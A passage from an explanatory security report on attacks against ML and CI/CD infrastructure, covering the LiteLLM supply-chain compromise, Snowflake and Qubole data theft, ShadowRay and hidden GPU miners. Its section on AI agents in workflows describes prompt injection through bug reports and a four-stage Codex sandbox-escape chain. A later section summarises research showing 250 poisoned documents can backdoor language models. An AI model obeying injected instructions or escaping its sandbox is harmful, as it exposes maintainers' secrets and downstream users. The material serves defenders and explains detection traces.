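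Boost Security's evidence casts some doubt on that explanation. The job's runs that it sampled from between 19 and 24 March had all installed the previous, clean version of Trivy, and LiteLLM's GitHub workflows didn't use trivy-action. Boost Security still considers Trivy the probable source, perhaps through a program file or container image that someone downloaded directly, but it couldn't identify the machine involved. The three decisions would have made a theft easier either way, but how this one happened remains unproven.

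On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM to PyPI, and soon afterwards they uploaded 1.82.8. Both contained a program that collected passwords, keys and tokens and sent them to an address resembling LiteLLM's own. In 1.82.7 it ran when another program loaded LiteLLM's server component, while in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nothing used LiteLLM.

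Someone uploaded these two LiteLLM versions to PyPI with valid publishing credentials, but neither version had a matching release tag on GitHub or came from the project's normal release pipeline. A reviewer could have found this by comparing PyPI with the project's own records, without examining the code.

A user posted a public warning at 11:48. At 12:49, the attackers closed it from Dholakia's GitHub account, which they controlled, and automated comments such as "Thanks, that helped!" began to flood the discussion. Boost Security later collected 334 comments, of which 293 were spam like this. The spam came from 123 accounts, 42% of them at least six years old, which suggests that the attackers were using accounts stolen from real developers. Between 12:58 and 13:01, the attackers made 70 of the company's private repositories public. That speed is itself a trace of the attack, because a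 person clicking through the settings couldn't have changed so many repositories in three minutes.

The TeamPCP campaign was only partly a living-off-the-land attack, if the test is whether the intrusion would have largely succeeded without added software. The group needed its credential-stealing program to get from one victim to the next. But it spread that program with the victims' accounts, labels and release tools, and the victims' customers installed it through pipelines that were working as intended.

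### How long the releases were available and how many they reached

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, ending when PyPI quarantined the two versions. But the company also says that anyone who installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages, may be affected. Boost Security notes that nobody had withdrawn the malicious package when the attackers closed the warning at 12:49. These accounts can all be true, because a quarantine by PyPI and a withdrawal by a project's maintainers are separate steps. Someone checking their own systems should use the longer window, since examining a few extra hours of logs takes little effort.

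If PyPI did act after 40 minutes, the packages were already unavailable when the user posted the warning. Closing the warning would then have caused few additional installations, but it could have delayed people who had already installed them and needed to replace their credentials.

The estimates of victims also measure different things. CloudSEK, a threat-intelligence company, estimates that the LiteLLM releases affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 CI/CD pipelines, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK says these numbers are a reconstruction of who was exposed and need independent verification. They work out at about 170 pipelines per organisation, which is possible for large companies but seems high as an average. LiteLLM says users of its official container image were safe because the image fixes the versions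 of its libraries.

Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, reports that TeamPCP's attacks compromised more than 1,000 organisations in total. One incident cannot have more victims than the entire campaign, so CloudSEK's estimate probably includes many organisations that could have installed the package but lost nothing. Waqas (2026), in *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks*, reports that the wider campaign exposed more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data.

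Australian police charged two men from Perth, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August 2026. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that they face 14 charges between them and that police allege both were "principal participants" who were paid in cryptocurrency. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) notes that the source code of TeamPCP's self-spreading program, Shai-Hulud, had been public since May. Other attackers can therefore reuse it whatever happens in court. LiteLLM had another suspicious release in October.

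### AI agents inside workflows

Some projects now use an AI agent to label every new bug report or review each proposed change, and the text it reads comes from strangers. If this authorised agent can also run commands, an attacker can use prompt injection, writing instructions in a bug report that the agent then carries out with the workflow's permissions. The attacker can do this without a stolen token and without proposing any code.

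These permissions can be broad. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the company's model in workflows, could by default read and change a repository's code, bug reports, proposed changes and workflow files. A researcher known as RyotaK found a flaw that let an attacker take over vulnerable public repositories by opening a single bug report. Anthropic's own repository for the component used the same workflow, so an attacker could have inserted malicious code there and reached the projects that depended on it. Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days of RyotaK's report in January and strengthened the component further in the spring.

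Attackers have tried similar methods in practice. According to rulestack's *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI*, the security company Radware found 83 bug reports, proposals and comments with commands hidden in their HTML, the code behind a web page. The posts targeted workflows in 61 repositories. Someone reading the page might see only an ordinary message, while a program reading the underlying text would also receive the command. Radware reportedly found evidence that the commands had run in only two cases. Most of the attempts may have failed, but a successful attack can also go unrecorded when the project keeps no log of what its agent did, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

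The most detailed public example comes from OpenAI's repository for Codex, its AI coding agent. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, examined a workflow that used Codex itself to label new bug reports. They work for Depi, a company that sells software for finding this kind of weakness. Their proposed attack had four stages:

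1. An outsider opens a bug report containing instructions for the agent. The workflow puts the report's text straight into the agent's prompt, and its settings allow any GitHub user to start it.
2. The agent runs the attacker's commands inside a sandbox, a set of restrictions on what it can reach. The commands escape through a debugging channel and read two access tokens from the memory of the program that controls the runner.
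3. With those tokens, the attacker leaves a malicious file in the shared cache, where a build workflow with more permissions will pick it up.
4. The attacker creates a fake Codex release. When a maintainer notices and deletes it, the deletion starts a prepared workflow that can obtain permission to publish the real Codex package.

In the fourth stage, a person's action is not reliable proof of authorisation. The maintainer would have deleted the release themselves, for a good reason, but without intending to start the workflow that followed.

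Worty and Madder write that the flaw "allowed us to gain control over the publishing pipeline" for the package, but the published evidence supports a narrower claim. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a Russian news report, explains that Depi demonstrated running commands and stealing tokens in its own test environment and didn't publish a malicious version of Codex. Depi tested the sandbox escape with settings that let the agent write to its working folder, but OpenAI's public workflow allowed it only to read. In June 2026, GitHub had also restricted cache writes from untrusted events, so the third stage would depend on the particular workflow's permissions.

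The early stages still matter because the researchers showed that keeping secrets out of an agent's environment variables doesn't protect them if the agent can access the memory of another program on the same runner. They haven't shown that the entire chain would have worked against OpenAI's repository as OpenAI had configured it.

According to Antipov, OpenAI fixed the vulnerable configuration and replaced the agent in the workflow with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands. It initially paid the researchers $1,000, and the final amount is still under review. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with the official package, and Codex users don't need to take any action. The task never required an agent that could run commands, since choosing a label only involves reading a bug report and returning a word or two.

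### Traces of each form of misuse

None of the traces in this table proves misuse by itself, and some disappear if an intruder deletes a run or a project doesn't keep its logs.

| Form | Legitimate use | Misuse | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow on a new branch | An engineer tests a change to the build | An intruder with a stolen token pushes a workflow that collects secrets | A branch and run that nobody at the project recognises; deleted runs and gaps in the run numbers |
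| Privileged trigger for proposals | A workflow labels or answers an outsider's proposal | The workflow runs the outsider's code with the project's secrets | A run record that combines the privileged trigger with a commit from an outsider's copy |
| Text copied into a command | A workflow writes a title or branch name to a log or file | The text contains a command, which the shell runs | Shell commands in a title, branch name or file name; a step that takes far longer than usual |
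| Configuration and test files | Build tools read the project's settings and run its tests | A changed file makes a trusted tool run the attacker's code | Changes to settings or tests that don't fit the stated purpose of the proposal |
| Version label on a shared component | Maintainers move the label so that users get corrections | An intruder points the label at malicious code | A label pointing outside the project's normal history; a different commit in the user's log under the same label |
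| Build configuration | Staff or a service account set up a new job | An intruder adds a job that a trusted machine carries out | A new job or project from an account that doesn't normally create them; an unexpected network tunnel |
| Registered runner | A company adds its own machine for special hardware | An intruder registers a machine they control and sends it jobs | A registration with an unfamiliar name or no matching machine in the company's inventory |
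| Publishing token | The release job uploads a new version | An intruder uploads a malicious version directly | A version on the public index with no matching release label or pipeline run |
| AI agent in a workflow | The agent labels bug reports or reviews proposals | Prompt injection makes the agent run commands or reveal secrets | Hidden instructions in the post; commands in the job log that have nothing to do with the agent's task |

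## Misuse of data-preparation jobs and analytics platforms

Intruders in build systems mostly look for credentials to reach something more valuable. Data-preparation jobs and analytics platforms already hold customer records and training data, so an intruder who controls one may not need to access any other system.

A data-preparation job needs broad permissions for its ordinary work. It often reads whole tables because engineers don't know in advance which fields will help the model. It can drop, change or label rows before they reach the training data, and it may also export a copy of the data to another team or an outside service.

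An intruder can misuse these permissions to steal data or to tamper with what a model learns. To steal data, the intruder needs permission to read it and a way to get it out. Tampering requires permission to change the data or the job's settings.

### What notebooks, warehouses and outside services can reach

A notebook is a web page where an analyst writes code, runs it a few lines at a time and sees the results. The code runs on a rented machine with the permissions of an assigned role, which may extend far beyond the analyst's project. SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* examined the default role in SageMaker, Amazon's service for building models. The role let a notebook list, read and write every storage bucket (a top-level container for files) in the company's AWS account. The researchers used it to download files belonging to a separate SageMaker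 workspace. Amazon has since narrowed the default, but only for new roles, so notebooks using older roles keep the broad permissions until someone changes them.

According to Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker*, the default role also grants access to Amazon's Glue service, which runs data-preparation jobs, and to Lambda, which runs small programs on demand. Aqua Security found excessive default permissions in Glue and showed how someone with limited access to it could affect other services. An intruder who starts in a notebook may therefore be able to interfere with scheduled jobs that the notebook's owner has never opened.

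A notebook can also give an intruder a way back in. Rescana's *AI-Powered Intrusion Achieves Full Admin Access in 8 Minutes* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the security company Sysdig, describes a script that started a notebook server open to the internet. The server gave access to the machine without AWS credentials, so cancelling the stolen credentials wouldn't have shut the intruder out. The machine ran for only five minutes. The intruder also spread the work over 19 identities and changed network address with every request, so counting requests by identity or address is less useful.

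A data warehouse, such as Snowflake or Google's BigQuery, is a database for analysing large amounts of information. People and programs use it by sending queries, which can count last month's bookings or copy the whole bookings table to another location.

Many companies also let an outside analytics service work on their data. The service may hold an access token for the company's data warehouse, or it may use a role that the company created in its own cloud account. In both cases, the service's requests arrive under an identity that the company has already approved.

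### Theft with the platform's own functions

Stealing from a data warehouse takes no special software, because the functions for moving data are part of the product. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, demonstrates a BigQuery query that writes its results into a table in the thief's project. The thief must first give the victim's account permission to write to that table, but the victim has no log of this change because it is made in the thief's project. The victim therefore has to look for the query itself, which names the destination table.

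Snowflake can likewise copy a table to an outside storage address. The cloud-security company Mitiga (2024) recommends searching the query history for such addresses. An intruder can also change who has access to the data. AWS asks customers whether someone could add an outside account to an existing role without anyone noticing. The intruder could then return from their own account without the stolen credential.

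*Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* (Pernet, 2024) reports that a group called UNC5537 stole data from Snowflake customers in 2024 by logging in with valid credentials that it had bought or that malware had stolen earlier. Mandiant (2024), a security company that investigated the thefts, found no evidence that they came from a breach of Snowflake's own systems. It traced every incident it handled to a customer's stolen credentials. UNC5537 advertised the data for sale and tried to extort many of the victims.

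The number of victims is uncertain. Pernet writes that the group took data from about 165 organisations, while Apostol (2024), in *Around 165 Snowflake Customers Impacted in the Data Theft Incident*, writes that about 165 customers received a notification. A company might receive one because its credentials were exposed, even if it lost no data, so the number of thefts may be lower.

Mandiant's guide to searching Snowflake's logs relies on the fact that an intruder doesn't know the database and has to explore it first, whereas a nightly reporting program reads the same tables each time. In several cases, many queries about users' permissions came before the theft. The stolen accounts also read many more different tables than usual. Mandiant recommends comparing each account with its own average, because a busy service account's totals can hide an intruder's activity. Mitiga also looks for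 client programs that a user rarely uses. Snowflake keeps the relevant records for a year by default, so a customer can search for a theft months afterwards.

These signs are less reliable in a company that trains models, where an engineer assembling a new training set may also check their permissions and explore unfamiliar tables.

In April 2026, attackers reached Snowflake customers through a supplier, the analytics company Anodot. RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers via Anodot Third-Party SaaS Integration* (2026) reports that the attackers had stolen authentication tokens from Anodot and used them mostly to take data from Snowflake. One victim was the video service Vimeo. According to ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Affecting 119,000 Users* (2026), the attackers released more than 106 GB of data after ransom negotiations reportedly failed. Stronger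 passwords for Vimeo's employees would probably not have helped, because the attackers came in through Anodot's connection.

### The Qubole intrusions of October 2026

Qubole, a cloud platform for processing large datasets, works inside its customers' AWS accounts. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026), in *Trusted by Default*, an investigation by the security company Wiz, explain how customers normally give a vendor this access:

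1. The customer creates a role in their own account. Its trust policy, which lists who may use the role, names the vendor's AWS account.
2. The policy usually also requires an External ID, a code that the vendor must present.
3. When the vendor has work to do, a user or program in its account asks AWS for the role and presents the code.
4. AWS checks the request and returns temporary credentials with the role's permissions.

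This arrangement is sensible because customers don't have to hand over long-lived keys, as Le Monde Informatique's *Qubole : des accès cloud oubliés exposent les entreprises au vol de données* (2026) points out.

Between 14 and 26 October 2026, an intruder used credentials from Qubole's account to request its customers' roles. Every request that Morrow and colleagues attributed to the intruder included an External ID and succeeded. The vendor has to know the External ID to present it, so requiring one may offer little protection once someone has broken into the vendor.

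*One Stolen Vendor Key, Every Customer's Data Exposed* (2026), by Sentra, the data-security company that first noticed the campaign, describes an intruder who began cautiously, with a single low-value role, and took thousands of customer-profile files. Within minutes the intruder had moved on to every role that trusted Qubole, spending about a second on each, and started downloads that continued over the following days. Finally, the intruder collected backups of production databases.

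In each environment, the intruder listed the buckets that the role could reach, listed their contents, and then downloaded the files. Morrow and colleagues believe the theft was opportunistic, because the intruder took whatever each role could read, sometimes whole buckets in one session. The intruder also collected passwords and keys from the services where AWS customers store them, about 100 in seven minutes by Sentra's count.

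The intruder used TruffleHog, a program that finds and checks leaked secrets, to test the stolen credentials. The investigators also found a file on the intruder's server that could put a victim's computer under remote control, but know of no case in which anyone used it. The intruder could have stolen the data without either program, so the campaign counts as a living-off-the-land attack.

Many of the affected customers had stopped using Qubole but never removed its access, so AWS still permitted Qubole's account to read their data. Sentra reports that the roles had been idle since the spring.

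Some details in the logs matched Qubole's normal requests and others didn't:

| Detail | Qubole's normal requests | The intruder's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Calling account | Qubole's AWS account | The same account |
| External ID | Correct | Correct |
| User within the account | Included the user that the intruder adopted on 18 October | At first a user with no known legitimate activity, later one that Qubole's platform also used |
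| Network | AWS's own infrastructure | Mullvad, a service that hides a user's address, and a server rented from the hosting company OVH |
| Activity in October | None in most affected environments | Sudden use of roles, many of them long idle |

Sentra writes that there was no normal Qubole activity during the attack, so every session belonged to the intruder. Morrow and colleagues found no normal activity in most, but not all, of the environments they observed. A customer who still used Qubole couldn't have treated every request as hostile and would have had to check where each one came from.

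The intruder's session names were another clue. They shared an unusual prefix, followed by a word for what the session did. Another intruder could easily choose names that look normal.

What the intruder took is harder to establish. AWS's management log records a request for a role and the listing of buckets, but not the reading of individual files. Customers have to turn on additional logging to record those reads. Without it, a victim could prove that the intruder had got in and listed the buckets, but couldn't tell from the log which files the intruder had copied.

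According to Le Monde Informatique, Wiz advises Qubole's customers to check their logs from 1 October onwards, a period that includes a smaller campaign from 8 to 11 October in which someone used customers' AWS keys for Qubole. Investigators haven't established a link between this campaign and the larger one. Customers should also replace their credentials, but doing so doesn't end temporary sessions that AWS has already granted.

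The total number of victims is unclear. Sentra refers both to "more than a dozen organizations" and to dozens of affected Qubole customers, and Wiz gives no figure.

### Tampering with what a model learns

Sentra found that the Qubole intruder copied data without changing or deleting anything. But an intruder whose role can also write, as SageMaker's old default role could, might change the training data or the rules that select it. At Quillmere, a small change to any of these settings in the Sunday job could affect the support assistant:

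- **The filter** decides which tickets the job keeps. If an intruder adds a rule that drops every ticket mentioning refunds, the assistant won't learn about changes to the refund policy and may keep giving hotel staff outdated answers.
- **The label rule** decides which replies the model should imitate. Quillmere uses replies that customers rated four or five stars. An intruder could exempt one support account from that rule, then use the account to write replies that send hotels to a fake payment page.
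- **The source list** names the places the job reads from. If an intruder adds a folder that outsiders can upload to, they can keep feeding text to the model without ever entering the pipeline again.

An engineer might make similar changes for good reasons, for example because refund tickets often contain bank details. The job would report success in either case.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

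A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Earlier research on planting backdoors assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Each standard run used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training data per parameter. The researchers also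 trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity (a score of how unpredictable text is) of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

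The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An earlier experiment had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

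The team's fine-tuning experiments, in which they trained existing models further on smaller datasets, are closer to what Quillmere does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public service. Without the trigger, the Llama model behaved normally and scored about as well as an unpoisoned one, so Quillmere's usual pre-release tests could easily miss such a backdoor.

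The study has important limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, chosen partly because it is easy to measure during training. More complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent misusing its tools in particular circumstances, might require more poisoned examples. The researchers also didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that make a model helpful and safe, and they describe earlier studies of this as inconclusive. In a separate experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

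Quillmere shouldn't treat 250 as a safety threshold, because that number comes from models trained from scratch and the study doesn't measure the effect of changing a filter, which needs no trigger. The more useful finding for Quillmere is that adding clean tickets may do little to dilute the poisoned ones. In an average week of about 4,100 tickets, 250 extra rows would probably stand out, but an intruder who controls the job could replace 250 existing rows and leave the total unchanged.

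The thefts from Qubole, Snowflake and Anodot customers aren't examples of tampering through a company's own jobs, but they are poor evidence that such tampering is rare. A theft is often discovered when the thief demands money or offers the data for sale, whereas someone who has altered a filter has good reason to keep it secret. The company might notice only that its model has become worse and assume that the week's data was the cause.

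### An extra output in Quillmere's nightly job

Besides the Sunday run, Quillmere has a nightly job that removes duplicates and guests' names from the day's closed tickets and writes the result to a folder that engineers use to test the assistant. One Wednesday morning, the job's settings contain a second output location.

Marsh, the engineer, may be moving the folder to new storage and writing to both places for a week in case something goes wrong. Or an intruder with Marsh's password may be copying the data to their own storage every night, before the job removes the guests' names.

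The job log for Tuesday night reads `nightly-tickets: 618 rows read, 2 outputs, succeeded`. On previous nights it listed one output. The log doesn't record where the second copy went. The job also writes this log itself, so an intruder who can edit the job's code could make it keep reporting one output.

The cloud provider keeps the storage log, so the job can't falsify it. What the log shows depends on what Quillmere has chosen to record. If it covers only Quillmere's own buckets, it will show the usual read and write but not a copy sent to someone else's bucket. If it covers every request that the job's identity makes, it will also show a write to a bucket outside Quillmere's account. That would be strong evidence against the explanation that Marsh was moving the folder, unless the outside bucket belongs to a supplier.

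A row count compares the number of tickets the job read with the number it wrote to the usual folder. On Tuesday the job read 618 tickets and wrote 615 after dropping three duplicates, which is normal. The count can't reveal the theft because copying a ticket elsewhere doesn't change either number.

The row count is more useful if the intruder tampers with the data. Suppose that, instead of adding an output, the intruder had changed the filter to drop the day's 47 refund tickets, or had rewritten some of the support team's replies without adding or removing any rows:

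| Record | Extra output | Refund tickets dropped | Replies rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job log | Two outputs instead of one | One output, succeeded | One output, succeeded |
| Storage log | A write to an outside account, if the log covers it | The usual read and a slightly smaller write | The usual read and write |
| Row count | 618 in, 615 out | 618 in, 568 out | 618 in, 615 out |

Someone would have to compare the output with the original tickets to find the rewritten replies. The history of the job's settings shows that `j.marsh` added the extra output at 5:40 p.m. on Tuesday, which is equally consistent with Marsh moving the folder and with a thief using Marsh's password.

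## Misuse of orchestration and training frameworks

An orchestration framework is software that schedules jobs and spreads them over machines. An intruder who alters a scheduled job, such as Quillmere's nightly run, has to hide inside work that somebody else set up, but an intruder who can use the framework itself can submit new jobs. The framework also controls the expensive processors that train models, which intruders can use directly to make money.

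### How a job gets onto a machine

Frameworks differ in detail, but submitting a job usually involves these steps:

1. A person or program sends a request to the framework's job interface. The request names the command to run, often the container image to run it in, and the resources it needs, such as two graphics processors (GPUs).
2. The framework checks whether the sender may submit jobs, if its administrators have turned on such a check.
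3. A scheduler looks for a machine with enough free capacity in the cluster, the group of machines that the framework manages together.
4. A job agent, a small program that runs permanently on that machine, starts the command under an account that the administrators chose.
5. The new process gets whatever access comes with that account. It can usually read the environment variables and shared folders, and on a rented machine it can often ask the cloud's metadata service for an access token.
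6. The framework stores the job's output and records whether it succeeded.

No step checks what the command does. Permission to submit a job is therefore permission to run any program with the cluster's access, which may be broader than the sender's own. Marsh's account at Quillmere can't open raw tickets, but on Sundays the preparation job leaves its token in the training machine's settings. Until the token expires at 1 p.m., Marsh, or a thief with Marsh's password, could submit a job that uses it to read guests' names. The scheduler's log would show Marsh and the storage log would show the preparation identity, so a reviewer would have to match the two by time.

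Some frameworks let administrators give each job a separate account. According to its documentation, Ray has no access controls between developers who share a cluster and leaves any separation to the cluster's operators.

### The ShadowRay attacks

Ray is free software that Anyscale maintains. For years its job interface had no login, so anyone who could reach it over a network could submit a job. Oligo Security reported in March 2024 that attackers had been doing this for at least seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The firm found hundreds of compromised clusters, whose owners included medical companies and universities.

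The attackers mined cryptocurrency and collected secrets. The clusters exposed database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for services including OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. They also exposed tokens for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An attacker could use these tokens to replace a company's published models. Oligo Security saw evidence that password hashes were stolen, but for many of the tokens it showed only that attackers could have taken them.

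Much of the evidence came from Ray's dashboard, a web page that displays past jobs and their output. The oldest entry was a job from 5 September 2023 that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets an attacker run commands on it. Attackers could read the same history because the dashboard also had no login.

Oligo Security estimated that the compromised machines and computing power might be worth almost a billion dollars. This is the value of what the attackers had access to, not what they earned or what the victims lost.

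*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how a different group attacked Ray clusters in 2025, using Ray's own functions at almost every stage. To find vulnerable servers, the attackers sent small jobs to Ray servers across the internet and watched an address that each job made the server contact. They then used further jobs to list the machines in the cluster and place a copy of the malicious program on each one through Ray's scheduler. When a job failed, they read the error message in its log and corrected the next attempt.

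The attackers also tried to stay inconspicuous. One program counted the cluster's processors and requested 60% of them, leaving enough capacity for the owner's work to continue. The miners ran under names that resembled parts of the operating system. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while a hidden process occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory. But the attackers didn't always keep to the 60% limit. Several compromised clusters ran at 99% processor use, possibly because rival groups were fighting over the same machines and shutting down one another's miners.

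GitLab removed the group's account on 5 November 2025. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub, and Wiz reports that they also switched to miners designed for GPUs. Infected machines checked for new instructions every 15 minutes, so the group could change its methods across the whole campaign within hours.

Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The number of victims must be much smaller, because some of those servers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion of the rest as vulnerable or compromised.

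The break-ins and the theft of secrets were living-off-the-land attacks because the attackers needed only Ray and the programs already on the machines. The cryptocurrency mining doesn't fit that description, since it depended on software the attackers brought in.

### Whether the missing login was a flaw

That classification assumes that the open job interface was a normal function of Ray, but Anyscale and the security researchers disagreed about whether it was.

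Researchers reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023. In *Update on Ray CVEs*, Anyscale (2023) said it had fixed four of them, and called the reports bugs rather than vulnerabilities. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the lack of a login. Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run code its users send, and that its documentation told them to keep it on a strictly controlled network. Adding a login would also be complicated and might break existing installations, so the company postponed it. Clusters that Anyscale hosted for customers already required authentication and weren't affected.

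Oligo Security accepted that Ray was safe on a closed network but argued that many users would never learn they needed one. Ray's guide to deploying on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, encouraged a setting that made the dashboard listen on every network connection. Industry experts Oligo consulted hadn't known that the dashboard accepted jobs.

Because of the disagreement, security scans could miss the flaw. The public list of known software flaws rated its severity 9.8 out of 10 but marked it "disputed", a label applied without judging which side is right. Many scanning tools skip disputed entries, and OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software, didn't list it in early 2024. A company could therefore get a clean scan while its job interface was open to the internet.

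Anyscale was right that the interface did what its documentation described. Even Lumelsky and Elbaz, whose company treats the interface as a vulnerability, write that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed". But the documentation failed to protect users, and the growth in exposed servers after the first campaign is good evidence of that. People who set up a cluster to train a model follow the installation guide and may never open the security page.

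### What Anyscale changed

After the first campaign, Anyscale published a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to outsiders. It later added token-based login in Ray 2.52. At first this protected only administrators who knew to turn it on, because Ray's *Token Authentication* still listed "disabled" as the default in May 2026. Ray's documentation now lists the login as on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for every cluster from 2.61.

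These changes don't affect a cluster that still runs an older version with the login off. OSV now lists the flaw but still marks it as disputed, with a note about the optional token. Reviewers therefore need to check each cluster's version and login setting rather than rely on scan results.

The token also does little to show who submitted a job, because every machine in the cluster and every person who connects to it must have the same one. When Ray runs on Kubernetes, the installation software puts the token in environment variables, so an attacker who gets one malicious job to run could probably copy the token and use it to regain access later. A newer option lets administrators grant access to named Kubernetes accounts instead, which makes it easier for a reviewer to find out whose credentials a job used. Ray's documentation warns that a cluster with a token still needs network isolation.

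### Miners that falsify their own readings

Attackers were still finding open Ray clusters in late October 2026. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes an intrusion, investigated by Elastic Security Labs, that began at an exposed Ray job agent. The intruder submitted jobs that ran NVIDIA's standard monitoring program to list the machine's GPUs, and sent the list to an outside server. An engineer might run the same program to check whether a model will fit. Another job opened a reverse shell, which the intruder used to add a key for logging in directly. The intruder could then work on the machine without submitting jobs, so the job log might show only the beginning of the attack.

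The rest was conventional malware. After gaining full control of the machine, the intruder installed miners, a program that hid files and processes, and an altered version of the NVIDIA software that supplies GPU readings to monitoring tools. The altered software reported 0% use, a random temperature between 36 and 46 °C, and a random power draw between 100 and 200 watts. An idle GPU usually draws less power than that, so the fake readings may be inconsistent, but few people would notice.

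Ray's dashboard missed the hidden mining in 2025. In this attack, even NVIDIA's own tool gave false readings, because the intruder controlled the machine that produced them. A reviewer needs a measurement from outside that machine, and the cloud provider's bill is often the easiest to get.

Quillmere rents its training machine by the hour and shuts it down when no job is running. Suppose the bill shows 61 hours for a week in which scheduled jobs ran for 14. The machine was on for 47 hours without a scheduled job, regardless of the GPU readings. This doesn't prove that anyone was mining cryptocurrency, because an engineer may have forgotten to shut the machine down. The comparison is also useless for a machine rented by the month, because mining doesn't change the bill. A power meter outside the machine is a better check in that case.

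### What valid credentials allow on training platforms

The attackers who exploited Ray needed no credentials, but Hawkins and Thompson of IBM's attack-simulation team studied what an intruder can do on platforms that require them. They tested BigML, Vertex AI and Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for building models. In their examples, the intruder first steals credentials by a common method, such as tricking a data scientist into approving a sign-in, finding a key in public code, or copying a token from an engineer's computer. The intruder could then export data and models, and also alter training data. Hawkins and Thompson also released MLOKit, a tool that automates much of this so that companies can test their defences, though attackers can use it too.

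A second study, Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, covered Amazon's SageMaker, Azure Machine Learning and MLflow, a widely used program for tracking experiments and storing models. IBM's team had carried out its scenarios during authorised tests of clients' systems, which makes them stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, though they don't show how often criminals do the same. The study gives the minimum access for several attacks on SageMaker:

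| Result | Access the intruder needs |
|---|---|
| Copy a model | Permission to read SageMaker's records and the company's storage |
| Replace a model with a file that runs the intruder's code when a server loads it | Permission to read SageMaker's records, and to read and write storage |
| Run a script on a notebook's machine every time it starts | Full administrative access to SageMaker |
| Run code on the training machine | Permission to change a code repository from which the training system fetches its instructions |

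An account with read-only SageMaker permissions may still be able to replace a model through its storage permissions, so someone who reviewed only the SageMaker permissions would miss the risk. SageMaker's old default role for notebooks included the necessary storage access. The replacement would keep the original model's name and version in the registry. The attack works because some model file formats can contain program code as well as numbers.

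An intruder can change the training code without SageMaker credentials. In Hawkins's example, the intruder finds a repository token on a shared drive and edits a project file. The training system then fetches and runs the new version as usual. Once on the training machine, the intruder can often find more credentials in its environment variables. MLflow's password was in a notebook, where a data scientist had typed it in plain text.

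### AI gateways

An AI gateway is a server that holds the keys a company uses to access models from several providers. The gateway issues each application a "virtual key" to send with its requests, then forwards those requests using the provider's real key. This lets administrators set spending limits and replace keys in one place. An intruder who gets into the gateway may obtain access to every provider at once, along with the virtual keys and the password of the gateway's database.

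*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes three intrusions that Microsoft investigated. One victim ran the LiteLLM gateway, another ran RAGFlow, which prepares documents and answers questions from them, and the third ran Kestra, a workflow orchestration framework.

| System | How the attackers probably got in | Normal functions they used | What they added |
|---|---|---|---|
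| LiteLLM | Two flaws that together allow an outsider to run commands without logging in | The gateway's access to its own settings; an ordinary database login with the password found there | A miner, disguised programs for remote control and a login key |
| RAGFlow | An unidentified weakness in a server open to the internet | The files that the application loads at startup; its procedure for saving a provider's key | Code that copied each key as someone entered it |
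| Kestra | A flaw that bypasses the login | Workflows that run commands; the controls for other containers; Kestra's own data store | A miner |

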